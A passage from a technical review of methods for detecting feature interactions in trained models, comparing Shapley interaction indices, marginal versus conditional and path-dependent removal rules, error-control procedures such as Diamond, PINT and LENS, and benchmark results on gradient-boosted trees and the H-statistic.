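| Factorization machine | 4 |
| FT-Transformer | 5 |

The two permutation procedures had no known interaction in their top five. The Kolmogorov–Arnold network gave all but one of its pairs the same FDR, so it produced no useful ranking.

The perfect result for the FT-Transformer comes from Expected Hessian. SHAP interaction values produced three hits out of five, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about error control. A top-five list tests the ranking rather than the cut-off, and nobody can calculate the true FDR without a complete list of interactions. Two proteins can also bind to each other without having a non-additive effect on the enhancer.

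Chen and colleagues explain some of the unlisted pairs as transitive. They argue that if A interacts with B and B with C, A and C may also appear to interact. For the pair Twist and Zeste, they name six possible intermediaries. This explanation is so flexible that it would probably fit many wrong pairs too. Two features can each interact with a third without interacting with each other, as the earlier example x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ showed. When a transitive pair appears, the fitted model has coupled two features that the process may not couple. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Diamond can't distinguish transitive interactions from direct ones, which interest scientists more.

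### Shuffling the outcome

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, take a simpler approach. Their procedure, PINT, compares the real model with models trained on a shuffled outcome. It can use Shapley values of single features, because in a model without interactions all rows with the same value of a feature have the same marginal Shapley value for it. Interactions spread these values out. PINT proceeds as follows:

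1. For each feature, fit a smooth curve through its Shapley values and measure how far the values scatter around it.
2. Shuffle the outcome column, retrain the model and measure the scatter again. Repeat this, for example, 100 times.
3. Flag a feature if its original scatter exceeds the 95% quantile of the shuffled results.

Shuffling the outcome leaves the correlations between features intact, so models trained on shuffled outcomes show how widely interaction scores can scatter from correlation and noise alone.

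Herbinger and colleagues tested PINT on the function

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂

where x₃ is x₂ plus a little noise, so the two have a correlation of about 0.9. A fourth feature has no effect. The only true interaction is between x₁ and x₂, but the product x₁x₃ can explain 79% of the variance of x₁x₂. A model can easily use some of each, which creates a spurious interaction between x₁ and x₃.

PINT was tested on support vector machines, a type of smooth nonlinear model, trained on 300 or 500 rows. With Shapley values, it flagged x₁ and x₂ in all 30 repetitions and never flagged x₃ or x₄. The H-statistic, an older measure of interaction strength, was above zero even for x₄, which has no effect and no correlation with the other features, so a non-zero score alone is not evidence of a real interaction.

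In another experiment, the outcome was pure noise, and PINT flagged each of four features in about 5% of 1,000 repetitions, as it should. When Herbinger and colleagues added an interaction and gradually strengthened it, PINT eventually detected it almost every time, and false positives for the other features fell toward zero.

PINT can still raise false alarms too often, because shuffling the outcome removes the main effects along with the interactions. Herbinger and colleagues call it a procedure rather than a formal test because the shuffled data represent only one of many ways for interactions to be absent. They prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% plus a term that measures how much more likely the model is to learn a spurious interaction from the real data than from the shuffled data. That term can be large. When the outcome was x₁ times the exponential of x₂, and x₃ was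 a near-copy of that exponential, the model could learn the simpler product x₁x₃, and PINT flagged x₃ in more than 5% of repetitions.

PINT also tests individual features rather than pairs. In a model of bike rentals, it flagged only hour and working day, which leaves one possible pair. In a model of criminal defendants' risk scores, it flagged all five features, which leaves ten possible pairs.

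### Significance within a fitted model

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) tests individual pairs of features for interactions. It divides one feature's range into intervals and calculates how much each row's prediction changes when that feature moves across the row's interval. Without interactions, this change would not depend on the other features. In each interval, the method fits a generalized additive model to the changes and tests whether each of the other features helps predict them. It then combines the p-values across intervals and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

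When Heiß and colleagues applied SAILS directly to a known function with nine features, it found the chosen feature's true partners with few false alarms. It also rejected a noise feature that had a correlation of 0.85 with the chosen one. Results were less clear for trained models. They varied more for an unrestricted XGBoost model, and SAILS often reported interactions with every feature for support vector machines. Some of these interactions may exist in the trained models, since nobody knows exactly which ones the models learned.

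Heiß and colleagues call the p-values from SAILS a heuristic because the changes come straight from the model, without random noise, so the test's assumptions don't hold. In an XGBoost model of a Moroccan city's power consumption, solar radiation appeared to interact with all six other features, with p-values no larger than about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such small values are strong evidence that the model's predictions contain these interactions, but they don't measure how likely the model was to learn them from noise in the city's data. SAILS therefore provides a different kind of error control from Diamond's.

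Interval estimates can account for this uncertainty. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* introduces RuleSHAP, which fits a Bayesian model made of linear terms and yes-or-no rules. The fit produces many plausible versions of the model. For a given pair of features in a given row, RuleSHAP calculates the marginal pairwise SII in each version and uses the middle 95% of the results as an interval. An interval that excludes zero counts as evidence of an interaction.

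RuleSHAP gets its rules from a random forest. Using the same outcomes to create the rules and to estimate their weights would make the intervals too narrow, so RuleSHAP trains the forest on artificial outcomes drawn from a distribution around an earlier forest's predictions.

In data from 10,000 participants in a Dutch health study, RuleSHAP found interactions of age with sex and ethnicity for blood pressure, and of age with sex, ethnicity, body mass index and glucose for cholesterol. Four artificial noise features had no significant Shapley values. In simulations, RuleSHAP also gave fewer false alarms for noise features than two other Bayesian methods. But the simulations tested only the Shapley values of single features, so the accuracy of the interaction intervals remains unproven. Each interval also covers one pair of features in one row, so an analyst who checks thousands of them has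 no guarantee about the share of false findings. The intervals apply only to RuleSHAP's own model, so they can't be used with an existing XGBoost model.

### A check on patient records

Another way to check a list of interactions is to add them to a simpler model and see whether that model then predicts new data better. In November 2026, Yan, Tsaftaris and five co-authors published such a test on the records of 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or older, of whom 3.85% had a fall or a related injury within a year. They trained a random survival forest, which predicts the time until an event, and used its Shapley values to recommend changes to a standard Cox regression.

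The recommended changes removed 15 of 59 features and added non-linear terms for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, as well as interactions of age with stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and a class of diuretics. On the held-out patients, the C-index rose from 0.715 to 0.719, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.001 to 0.007. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order of risk, so the new model ranked about four more pairs per thousand correctly. The gain can't be attributed to the interactions alone, because the non-linear terms were added and the features removed at the same time.

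*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, did test the changes separately. With a somewhat different cohort, adding only interactions raised the C-index from 0.805 to 0.811, while adding only non-linear terms left it at 0.805. So the interactions as a group carried information. But there were 221 of them, from a search that started with ten features. If the search covered the 36 features that remained after exclusions, only 305 pairs were possible.

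The selection method helps explain why the list is long. Yan and colleagues split the patients by one feature, such as age, and tested whether another feature's ordinary Shapley values differed between the groups. They didn't use an interaction index. Suppose a stroke adds the same risk at every age, but more of the older patients have had one. The Shapley values for stroke will then differ between the age groups without any interaction, and with thousands of patients even a small difference becomes statistically significant.

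Yan and colleagues report that existing literature supports all 221 interactions they recommend. If a literature search can support that many interactions, it isn't a demanding check, so the searches that Chen and colleagues used to defend some of Diamond's findings are also weaker evidence.

### What error control costs

Strict error control misses some real interactions. Chen and colleagues found that Diamond tends to overestimate the FDR, so it often stops earlier in the ranking than the target requires. The number of true pairs it finds also depends on the model, and the feedforward network and FT-Transformer did better than the others. A laboratory that can cheaply test 50 candidates may prefer a longer list with more errors.

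Diamond also handles only pairs, and Chen and colleagues leave higher orders to future work. The number of candidate groups grows steeply with group size, and the threshold formula would need a new derivation because a group of three can contain one, two or three knockoffs.

Finally, Diamond can't audit a model already in use, because it has to train a new one on the doubled table. It is also designed to leave out spurious interactions, which an auditor needs to see because they affect the model's decisions.

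## Whether an interaction belongs to the model or to the data

People who value Shapley interaction indices as exact descriptions of a model usually want to audit the model, while people who ask for error control usually want to draw scientific conclusions from the data. Both groups can start from the same index values if the features are independent. When features are correlated, the rule used to simulate a feature's absence can determine whether a pair appears to interact at all.

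### Correlation that looks like an interaction

The clearest case is again the sum x₁ + x₂ of two standard normal features with correlation r. Conditional removal gave the pair −1.6 at the row (1, 1) when the correlation was 0.8. The payoffs show where that value comes from:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | Conditional at (1, 1) with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | (1 + r)x₁ | 1.8 |
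| x₂ | x₂ | (1 + r)x₂ | 1.8 |
| both | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Value of the pair | 0 | −r(x₁ + x₂) | −1.6 |

With only two features, all the indices give the pair the same value, so switching to another index doesn't help. Averaging over rows doesn't help much either, because the conditional value is −r times the prediction in every row. At a correlation of 0.8, its average absolute size is 80% of the average absolute prediction, so a ranking by that average would treat the pair as very important. If the correlation is negative, the sign flips and the same sum looks synergistic.

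The −1.6 reflects the information that the two features share. Once we know that x₁ is 1, we expect an output of 1.8, so learning that x₂ is also 1 adds only 0.2, whereas learning it first would have added 1.8. This overlap is a property of the data, but it isn't an interaction in the sense of non-additivity, because the function is a sum.

Conditional removal can produce a nonzero interaction with a feature that the model ignores. If the model is just x₁, the payoff when only x₂ is known is r·x₂, and the interaction between the two features is −r·x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 with r = 0.8, the interaction is −0.8.

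### Three versions of functional ANOVA

Fumagalli and colleagues show that each removal rule leads to its own functional ANOVA, and that the three versions depend on the data to increasing degrees:

- Baseline functional ANOVA compares the row with one reference row. The data matter only if the analyst uses them to choose the reference.
- Marginal functional ANOVA compares the row with the whole population. It keeps the dependence among the removed features but breaks their link to the known ones.
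- Conditional functional ANOVA keeps that link too. Its terms describe how the expected prediction changes as feature values become known.

They work out all three for two normal features, with and without a product term. For x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂ with standard normal features and a baseline of zero, their formulas become:

| Term | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | cr | cr |
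| Feature 1 | x₁ | x₁ − cr | (1 + r)x₁ + cr(x₁² − 1) |
| Pair | c·x₁x₂ | c(x₁x₂ + r) | c(x₁x₂ + r) − r(x₁ + x₂) − cr(x₁² + x₂²) |

At the row (1, 1), with c = 1 and r = 0.8, the values are:

| Term | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Each single feature | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Pair | 1 | 1.8 | −1.4 |
| Sum of all terms | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The function now contains a product with a positive coefficient, but conditional removal gives the pair a negative value. At this row that value is 0.2c − 1.6, which is positive only when c exceeds 8. Correlation can therefore hide a strong interaction as well as create the appearance of one.

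Marginal removal still depends partly on the data. It gives the pair 1.8 instead of 1 because the product averages 0.8 in the data and the rule measures departures from averages. But correlation changes the value only when c isn't zero, so it can't create an interaction in an additive model.

That protection applies to predictions for single rows, but not to every payoff built from them. Fumagalli and colleagues also define a global sensitivity game, in which v(S) is the variance, across the data, of the model's output when only the features in S are known. For x₁ + x₂ with r = 0.8, this variance is 3.6 when both features are known. When only one is known, it is 1 under marginal removal and 3.24 under conditional removal. The pair's interaction score is therefore +1.6 under marginal removal and −2.88 under conditional removal, although the model is additive. An analyst who wants one score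 per pair for a whole dataset can avoid the problem by computing each row's interaction score under marginal removal and averaging the absolute values, which are all zero here.

### The arguments for each rule

Supporters of marginal removal want to explain the program that makes the predictions. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, lenders must tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* discusses this duty and describes marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". A lender using conditional removal could name a factor that was not used to compute the score, as in the model that ignored x₂.

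Janzing and co-authors argued in 2020 that marginal removal is generally preferable from a causal perspective, and Liu and colleagues agree. Marginal removal imitates changing one input of a program by hand, which leaves the other inputs as they were, however strongly the features are correlated among real people.

The main objection to marginal removal is that it evaluates the model on inputs that may be unlike any in its training data. Suppose x₁ is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Real rows with this x₁ have x₂ values around 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Marginal removal draws x₂ from the whole population, so about 42% of draws fall below −0.2, more than three standard deviations below the mean for such rows.

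An auditor can accept such queries, but they are a bigger problem for a scientist. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree in the data, and each equals 1 in half of the rows. The three models below then make identical predictions for every row that anyone has observed:

| Model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Output if the features differ | Marginal value at (1, 1) | Conditional value at (1, 1) |
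|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 · (x₁ AND x₂) | 0 | 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 · (x₁ OR x₂) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Each marginal value is correct for its own model, but we can't determine from the data which model matches the process, so the marginal value of the process is unknown. Liu and colleagues make the general point that learning the marginal payoffs of the process requires either independent features or an assumption about how the function behaves outside the data, such as a parametric form.

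Conditional removal needs no such assumption. When the target is the process, its payoff is the expected outcome given the known features, which an analyst can estimate by training a model on those features alone. However, all three models get −1 in the last column. The conditional value is stable because it doesn't reflect the differences between a sum, an AND and an OR. "True to the data" therefore doesn't mean that the value shows how the process combines the features. Conditional payoffs are also much harder to compute.

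*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* mentions the compromise of grouping strongly dependent features before computing anything. If x₁ and x₂ count as one player in the additive example, the group gets 2 at (1, 1) under both rules. This works well when the analyst cares about the group as a whole, but it cannot show whether the group's members interact.

### The rule inside tree software

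Many analysts use neither rule, because software for tree models often defaults to path-dependent removal. Researchers differ on what this method approximates. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) presents TreeSHAP as an approximation of conditional expectations, while Liu and colleagues trace the path-dependent version to an old approximation of marginal expectations.

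The difficulty is that the branch shares used in place of a missing feature come from training rows that have already passed the tests higher up the path, so they reflect the features tested above the split but none of those tested below it. The rule therefore behaves like conditional removal when the feature at the top of a tree is known and the lower one is missing, and like marginal removal when the lower one is known and the top one is missing. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* calls this the path dependency problem and says that the method implicitly treats the splitting features as independent of the others.

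A very fine tree can reproduce x₁ + x₂ almost exactly while making all its tests on x₁ before any on x₂. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the payoff is 1.8x₁ when only x₁ is known and x₂ when only x₂ is known, so the pair's interaction value is −0.8x₁. If the tree tests x₂ first, the value is −0.8x₂.

| Removal rule | Value at (1, 1) | Value at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 |
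| Conditional | −1.6 | 0 |
| Path-dependent, x₁ tested first | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Path-dependent, x₂ tested first | −0.8 | +0.8 |

At (1, −1), marginal and conditional removal both give the pair an interaction of zero, but path-dependent removal gives a nonzero interaction whose sign depends on the order of the splits. A boosted ensemble sums many trees with different split orders, so its path-dependent interaction depends on which trees training happened to produce.

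According to the documentation of SHAP, the Python library that provides TreeSHAP, the tree explainer's default setting, "auto", uses marginal removal if the analyst supplies background data and path-dependent removal otherwise. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.47, which introduced this setting, to March 2025. The behavior is older, since *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) already describes marginal removal as the default whenever someone provides a reference dataset.

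According to the documentation, SHAP interaction values are path-dependent when the analyst supplies no background data. The entry for interaction values doesn't specify which rule applies when the analyst supplies them, and the release notes from March 2025 to May 2026 list no new support for marginal interaction values. Supplying background data therefore doesn't prove that the interaction values are marginal, and neither does a table with the correct sum.

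A small experiment can show whether the rule is path-dependent or marginal. It uses a single tree of depth 2, trained on the earlier sum of two yes-or-no features that agree in 90% of rows. At the row (1, 1), each off-diagonal cell of the SHAP table should be −0.2 if the rule is path-dependent and zero, up to rounding, if it is marginal.

shapiq, a library for Shapley interactions of any order, documents its choice more clearly. Its tree explainer uses path-dependent removal unless the analyst sets the mode to "interventional" and supplies a reference dataset. Someone used to SHAP could easily get this wrong. According to the source code of shapiq, supplying reference data without changing the mode leaves the explainer in path-dependent mode, and the data then have no effect on the values.

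Both modes offer SII and k-SII, but only the interventional mode offers Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap. An analyst who computes k-SII with the default settings and then switches modes to get Shapley–Taylor changes both the index and the removal rule. If the two results differ, the reason could be higher-order interactions, correlated features or both. To compare the indices fairly, the analyst would need to compute both in the interventional mode with the same reference rows.

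The default is harmless when the features are independent, as in the shapiq documentation's example of a random forest trained on five independent features. When features are correlated, an interaction computed with tree software's default method needs a second calculation before anyone interprets it as a property of the model.

### Credit for a feature that adds nothing

The choice of target also matters when the payoff is predictive power. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, study a chain in which each variable affects only the next:

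X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y

X₁ has a variance of 1, and each arrow adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ say nothing more about Y. The payoff is the variance in Y that the known features explain. It is 1 for X₁ alone, 2 for X₂ alone or for X₁ and X₂ together, and 3 for any set that contains X₃. The six possible orders give these contributions:

| Order of arrival | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
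|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

X₂ gets almost half as much credit as X₃ because the average includes orders in which X₂ arrives first and stands in for it.

Interaction indices have the same problem. The same payoffs give an SII of −0.5 for {1, 2}, −0.5 for {1, 3} and −1.5 for {2, 3}. The Möbius coefficient of the triple is +1, so k-SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap at order 3 all give a positive three-way interaction, even though the expected outcome is just X₃, which involves one feature and no interaction. The +1 only corrects for overlap that the negative pairwise values subtract too many times.

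To fix this, Zheng and Raskutti replace each feature's average contribution with its smallest. The smallest contribution is 0 for X₁ and X₂ and 1 for X₃, so they keep only X₃. The method requires what they call null monotonicity, meaning that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. They prove that this condition holds if the outcome doesn't cause any of the features and every independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than an accidental cancellation.

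That second assumption is a serious restriction for interactions. Suppose the outcome is the XOR of two independent fair coins, so it is 1 when exactly one coin is 1. Neither coin alone predicts the outcome, but together they determine it. Each coin's smallest contribution is zero, so MinShap would discard both. The XOR violates the assumption, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover features that matter only in combination. MinShap also selects single features and doesn't score groups.

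The credit that X₁ and X₂ get depends on the payoff and the removal rule as well as on averaging. If a model has learned to output X₃ and the analyst explains its predictions with marginal removal, X₁ and X₂ get zero in every row, and so does every group, even though the Shapley formula still averages over coalitions. Changing the payoff and the removal rule would therefore be enough for an audit of that model.

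Whether zero is the right answer for X₁ depends on the analyst's goal. Raising X₁ by one unit in the real world would raise X₂, X₃ and eventually Y by one unit on average. Marginal removal misses this effect because it changes one column while leaving the others alone. Its other name, "interventional", refers to an intervention on the model's inputs. A doctor choosing a treatment needs a causal model of the patient, which neither removal rule provides.

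### Choosing the target first

Much of the disagreement goes away once analysts state what they want to learn before computing any values. Marginal removal is the better choice for finding out which features a deployed model combines, because a non-zero value for a pair proves that the model combines those two features. Conditional removal is better for deciding whether to collect a second measurement when the first is already available, because that decision depends on how much the two overlap in the data. Someone who wants to know whether the process that generated the data combines two features can start with marginal values, but must also show that the model learned the right function. Fitting the best additive model for comparison, as DIP does, is one way to test that.

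The analyst can then compute interaction values under both rules for the same model, rows, index and order. If the marginal value of a pair is zero in every row and the conditional value isn't, the dependence in the data explains the conditional value. If both are non-zero, the model contains an interaction between the two features, and the difference between the values shows how much the dependence changes the result. A conditional value near zero can't rule out an interaction, since the product in the earlier example would have a conditional value of zero at (1, 1) if c were 8.

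For trees, path-dependent removal can't replace conditional removal in this comparison. The tree explainers in SHAP and shapiq offer no true conditional rule, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional distributions separately or train models on subsets of the features. Comparing path-dependent with marginal removal is still useful, because a large gap suggests that a default explanation reflects correlation and the arrangement of splits. This check now takes little compute. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents Woodelf, a single algorithm that computes pairwise values under either path-dependent or marginal removal, depending on whether the analyst supplies background data. shapiq can pass large marginal calculations to it.

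When the goal is to understand the process that generated the data, and two features almost never differ, as in the example of the sum, the AND and the OR, no removal rule can determine from the existing table whether the features interact. The scientist needs new rows in which one feature changes without the other, from an experiment or from a population where the two are less closely linked.

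## How well the indices recover known interactions from gradient-boosted trees

Nobody knows the true interactions in most real tables, so researchers test the indices on artificial data. They choose a function, generate rows from it, train a model on those rows and check whether an index identifies the features that the function combines. Errors can come from the index or the model. Computing the index on the true function instead of the trained model isolates the errors caused by the index.

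### Eight functions with known answers

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), Oh ran both kinds of test. Each dataset has eight features with values between 0 and 1, and the outcome follows one of eight functions:

| Scenario | Function |
|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ |
| Pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ |
| Suppressor | 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃ |
| Two pairs | 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅ |
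| XOR | (x₁ XOR x₂) + 0.5x₃ |
| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ |
| Correlated | same as Pair, but with x₁ and x₃ correlated at 0.8 |

Oh added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, trained a random forest, an XGBoost model and a neural network on 3,000 rows, and explained 20 new rows. Oh repeated this with five random seeds. For every row, each method scored all 28 pairs of features. The main measure is precision@k, the share of true pairs among the k highest-scored ones, where k is the number of true pairs. With one true pair, a random ranking would average about 0.04.

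Every column below except the last shows averages over the seven scenarios that contain an interaction. False values are the largest absolute values, in standard deviations of the output, that a method gave to a pair that doesn't interact.

| What the index explains | Index | Precision@k | Largest false value | Largest false value, additive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | k-SII | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
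| XGBoost | k-SII | 0.943 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.912 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Random forest | k-SII | 0.944 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Random forest | TreeSHAP | 0.906 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| Neural network | k-SII | 0.948 | 0.022 | 0.012 |

The theory predicts the perfect score on the true function, because marginal removal gives an interaction index of exactly zero to any two features that do not interact in the function. The errors on XGBoost therefore come mostly from training.

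Many of the misses are probably harmless. In the pair scenario, the true interaction value of a row is 5(x₃ − 0.5)(x₄ − 0.5), which is close to zero whenever either feature is close to its average. In about one row in eight, it is smaller than 0.031 standard deviations, so even a false pair with a weak score can outrank it. Averaging each pair's scores over rows removes this problem. When Oh did this, k-SII and TreeSHAP ranked the true pairs first in every scenario and for every model they could explain.

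The gap between k-SII and TreeSHAP comes from their removal rules, because at order 2 both give a pair its SII, apart from the factor of one half. Oh computed k-SII by marginal removal with 100 background rows. The TreeSHAP values did not change when Oh drew new background rows, which suggests that they came from path-dependent removal. They ranked pairs slightly worse than k-SII did, but on XGBoost their correlation with the true interaction values was 0.988, against 0.969 for k-SII. A sample of 100 background rows is small, and on a random forest the k-SII values of true pairs varied between samples by about 31% of their size.

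### More features, and a second benchmark

Eight features make an easy search, so Oh also hid five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features. Recall is the share of the five pairs that appear in a row's top five, averaged over XGBoost and random forests:

| Features | Possible pairs | TreeSHAP | k-SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
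| 100 | 4,950 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 0.74 | not run |

Recall hardly changes up to 100 features, although the number of wrong answers grows a hundredfold. Each figure is based on only 30 explained rows, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, and the drop at 200 features may be partly due to chance.

Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, trained XGBoost on 10,000 rows from each of twelve functions and repeated this with 32 seeds. The twelve included the ten functions from Tsang and colleagues that the Diamond simulations used. TreeSHAP interaction values ranked 87% of the true pairs in the top 15.

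Gao and Sun also ran published software for other methods on the same functions. SHAP-IQ, which estimates Shapley interactions from a sample of coalitions, found 72%, and Faith-Shap found 56%. Thirty features have more than a billion coalitions, so sampling error may explain much of the shortfall, but the experiment can't separate this error from the effect of the index. An exact algorithm is the safer choice for trees.

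### Friedman's H-statistic

The H-statistic is the older standard for this task. Friedman and Popescu introduced it in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It uses partial dependence functions: F(j) is the average prediction when feature j has a given value and the other features come from the data, and F(j, k) is the same for two features. After subtracting its average from each function,

H²(j, k) = Σ [F(j, k) − F(j) − F(k)]² / Σ F(j, k)²

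where both sums run over the rows. The result is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects leave unexplained.

Partial dependence is the same operation as marginal removal. If the features are independent, the expression in square brackets is the pair's Möbius coefficient, so the H-statistic and the Shapley indices start from the same quantity. The H-statistic then divides by the size of the joint effect, which causes most of its failures.

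An example adapted from Gao and Sun shows how. Take four independent features that are −1 or 1 equally often, and suppose a model has learned

10x₁ + x₁x₂ + 0.01x₃x₄

where the last term is a training error. For the true pair, the interaction contributes 1 to the variance and x₁ alone contributes 100, so H² is 1/101. For the false pair, the interaction is tiny but there is nothing else, so H² is 1. The SII has an absolute value of 1 for the true pair and 0.01 for the false one in every row, which is the right order.

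In Oh's benchmark, H² had perfect average precision on the true functions and the random forests, but 0.54 on XGBoost and 0.15 on the neural network. In Gao and Sun's benchmark, H² ranked 48% of the true pairs in the top 15. Removing the denominator of H² raised this share to 88% on the same XGBoost models, about the same as TreeSHAP. Of the false pairs in the H² top 15, 88% combined two features with no effect on the outcome.

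Two earlier studies also found that the H-statistic can report interactions between irrelevant features. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, trained a boosted tree model on a function with five relevant features, five irrelevant ones and a single interaction, between x₁ and x₂. The H-statistic missed this interaction and ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest, {8, 9} and {7, 10}. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, trained a random forest on the same function. H detected the true pair but also reported strong interactions among the irrelevant features. Most of these disappeared when they left out the statistic's denominator.

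Friedman and Popescu warned in the original paper that a high H doesn't mean that an interaction has much effect on the model's predictions. They suggested dividing by the variation of the whole model when looking only for influential interactions, and testing only features that are important. Either step would have prevented many of the later failures.

### What SHAP values fix and what they don't

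In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) compared the H-statistic with mean absolute SHAP interaction values across rows. Their test function is the sum of four features, the three products x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₁x₃, and the triple product x₁x₂x₃. They fitted a linear model with only these terms, so it could not include any other interactions, and repeated the experiment 30 times.

At first, H and the SHAP method both correctly gave x₁ and x₃ equal interaction strength with x₂. When Herbinger and colleagues shrank the main effect of x₁, H rose for the interaction between x₁ and x₂, although the interaction itself had not changed. The SHAP ranking stayed the same. In another version with small main effects, x₂ interacted twice as strongly with x₁ as with x₃, but H was close to 1 for both pairs.

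Correlation distorted both measures. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of about 0.9, H fell for that pair and the SHAP index rose. The index rose because marginal removal adds the features' covariance to the pair value of the term x₁x₂. These features range from −1 to 1, so the covariance is about 0.3 and the pair value is x₁x₂ + 0.3. Its average size is about 0.6, compared with 0.25 if the features were independent. Correlation can't create an interaction under marginal removal, but it can move a real one up the ranking past a stronger interaction between independent features.

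### How trees create false interactions

In Oh's additive scenario, the true function has no interactions, yet both tree models had some. A small example, based on one from Gao and Sun, shows where they come from. The true function is 3x₁ + 2x₂, with features that are −1 or 1. A tree with three leaves splits on x₁ first and then on x₂, but only in the branch where x₁ is 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | True output | Tree's output |
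|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The tree's output equals 3x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, so it contains the product x₁x₂, which is absent from the true function. A later tree can correct the error by splitting on x₂ in the other branch. But boosting makes only a small part of each correction at a time, and training usually stops before the trees completely cancel each other's errors.

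False interactions tend to join two important features. Gao and Sun measured them on functions with only single-feature effects. In every run, a single XGBoost model had about three false pairs whose interaction strength exceeded 2% of the spread of its predictions, so a 2% threshold would not have excluded all the false pairs.

Diamond, the knockoff method described earlier, can also falsely report these pairs as interactions. It uses SHAP interaction values when the model is XGBoost. Gao and Sun ran Diamond's official code on an additive function with 50 features. It reported at least one pair in 90% of runs, and every reported pair was false, so the false discovery rate was 0.9 instead of the target of 0.2. In 96% of the false pairs, both features had real individual effects. Knockoffs have no such effects, so they can't serve as controls for these pairs. When Gao and Sun ran Diamond on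 the ten functions from its own benchmark, the rate was 0.07, again within the target. Those functions all contain interactions, which makes it easier to keep the share of false pairs low.

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, trains two models on separate rows and keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces the shape of its interaction at a meaningful strength. It kept a false pair in 7 of 120 XGBoost runs on additive functions. When the only check was that a pair was strong in both models, false pairs still appeared in every run. Both models coupled the important features, but in different ways. Averaging absolute SII values discards the interaction's shape, so comparing these averages between two models would probably have the same weakness.

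Friedman and Popescu proposed two remedies. The first reduces accidental couplings by favoring splits on features that the tree has already used higher up the same path. The second measures how large false interactions usually are. Analysts fit an additive model, shuffle its errors among the rows, add them back to its predictions and train the full model on the result. Unlike the shuffled outcomes in PINT, this artificial data keeps the single-feature effects, so the measurement accounts for accidental couplings between important features. Friedman and Popescu used this method with the H-statistic, but it would also work with SHAP interaction values.

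### Correlated features and near-copies

Correlated features can also lead trees to learn the wrong interactions. Gao and Sun generated data with one true interaction, x₀x₁, and added noisy copies of both features, each with a correlation of 0.9 to its original. With 50 features, XGBoost learned part of the interaction through pairs that contained one original and one copy. LENS reported the true pair together with two of these proxy pairs in 19 of 20 runs. The proxy pairs were about a seventh as strong as the true pair and appeared in both models, so replication couldn't remove them. With a neural network, LENS reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

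SHAP interaction values that include the proxies would be right about the XGBoost model but wrong about the process.

Inglis and colleagues found a related error in random forests. When two features had purely additive effects but a correlation of about 0.92, even the version of H without the denominator showed a moderate interaction between them.

Oh's benchmark covers this problem only lightly. In one scenario, x₁, which acts alone, is correlated with x₃, which belongs to the true pair. There Oh also tried a form of conditional sampling, which takes replacement values from similar rows, and precision@k fell to 0.84 for XGBoost and 0.79 for the random forest. Oh tested this sampling only with Oh's own method, not with k-SII. That method uses the same replacement row in all four terms of each difference, so uncoupled pairs still get zero. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about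 the false interactions that true conditional removal creates.

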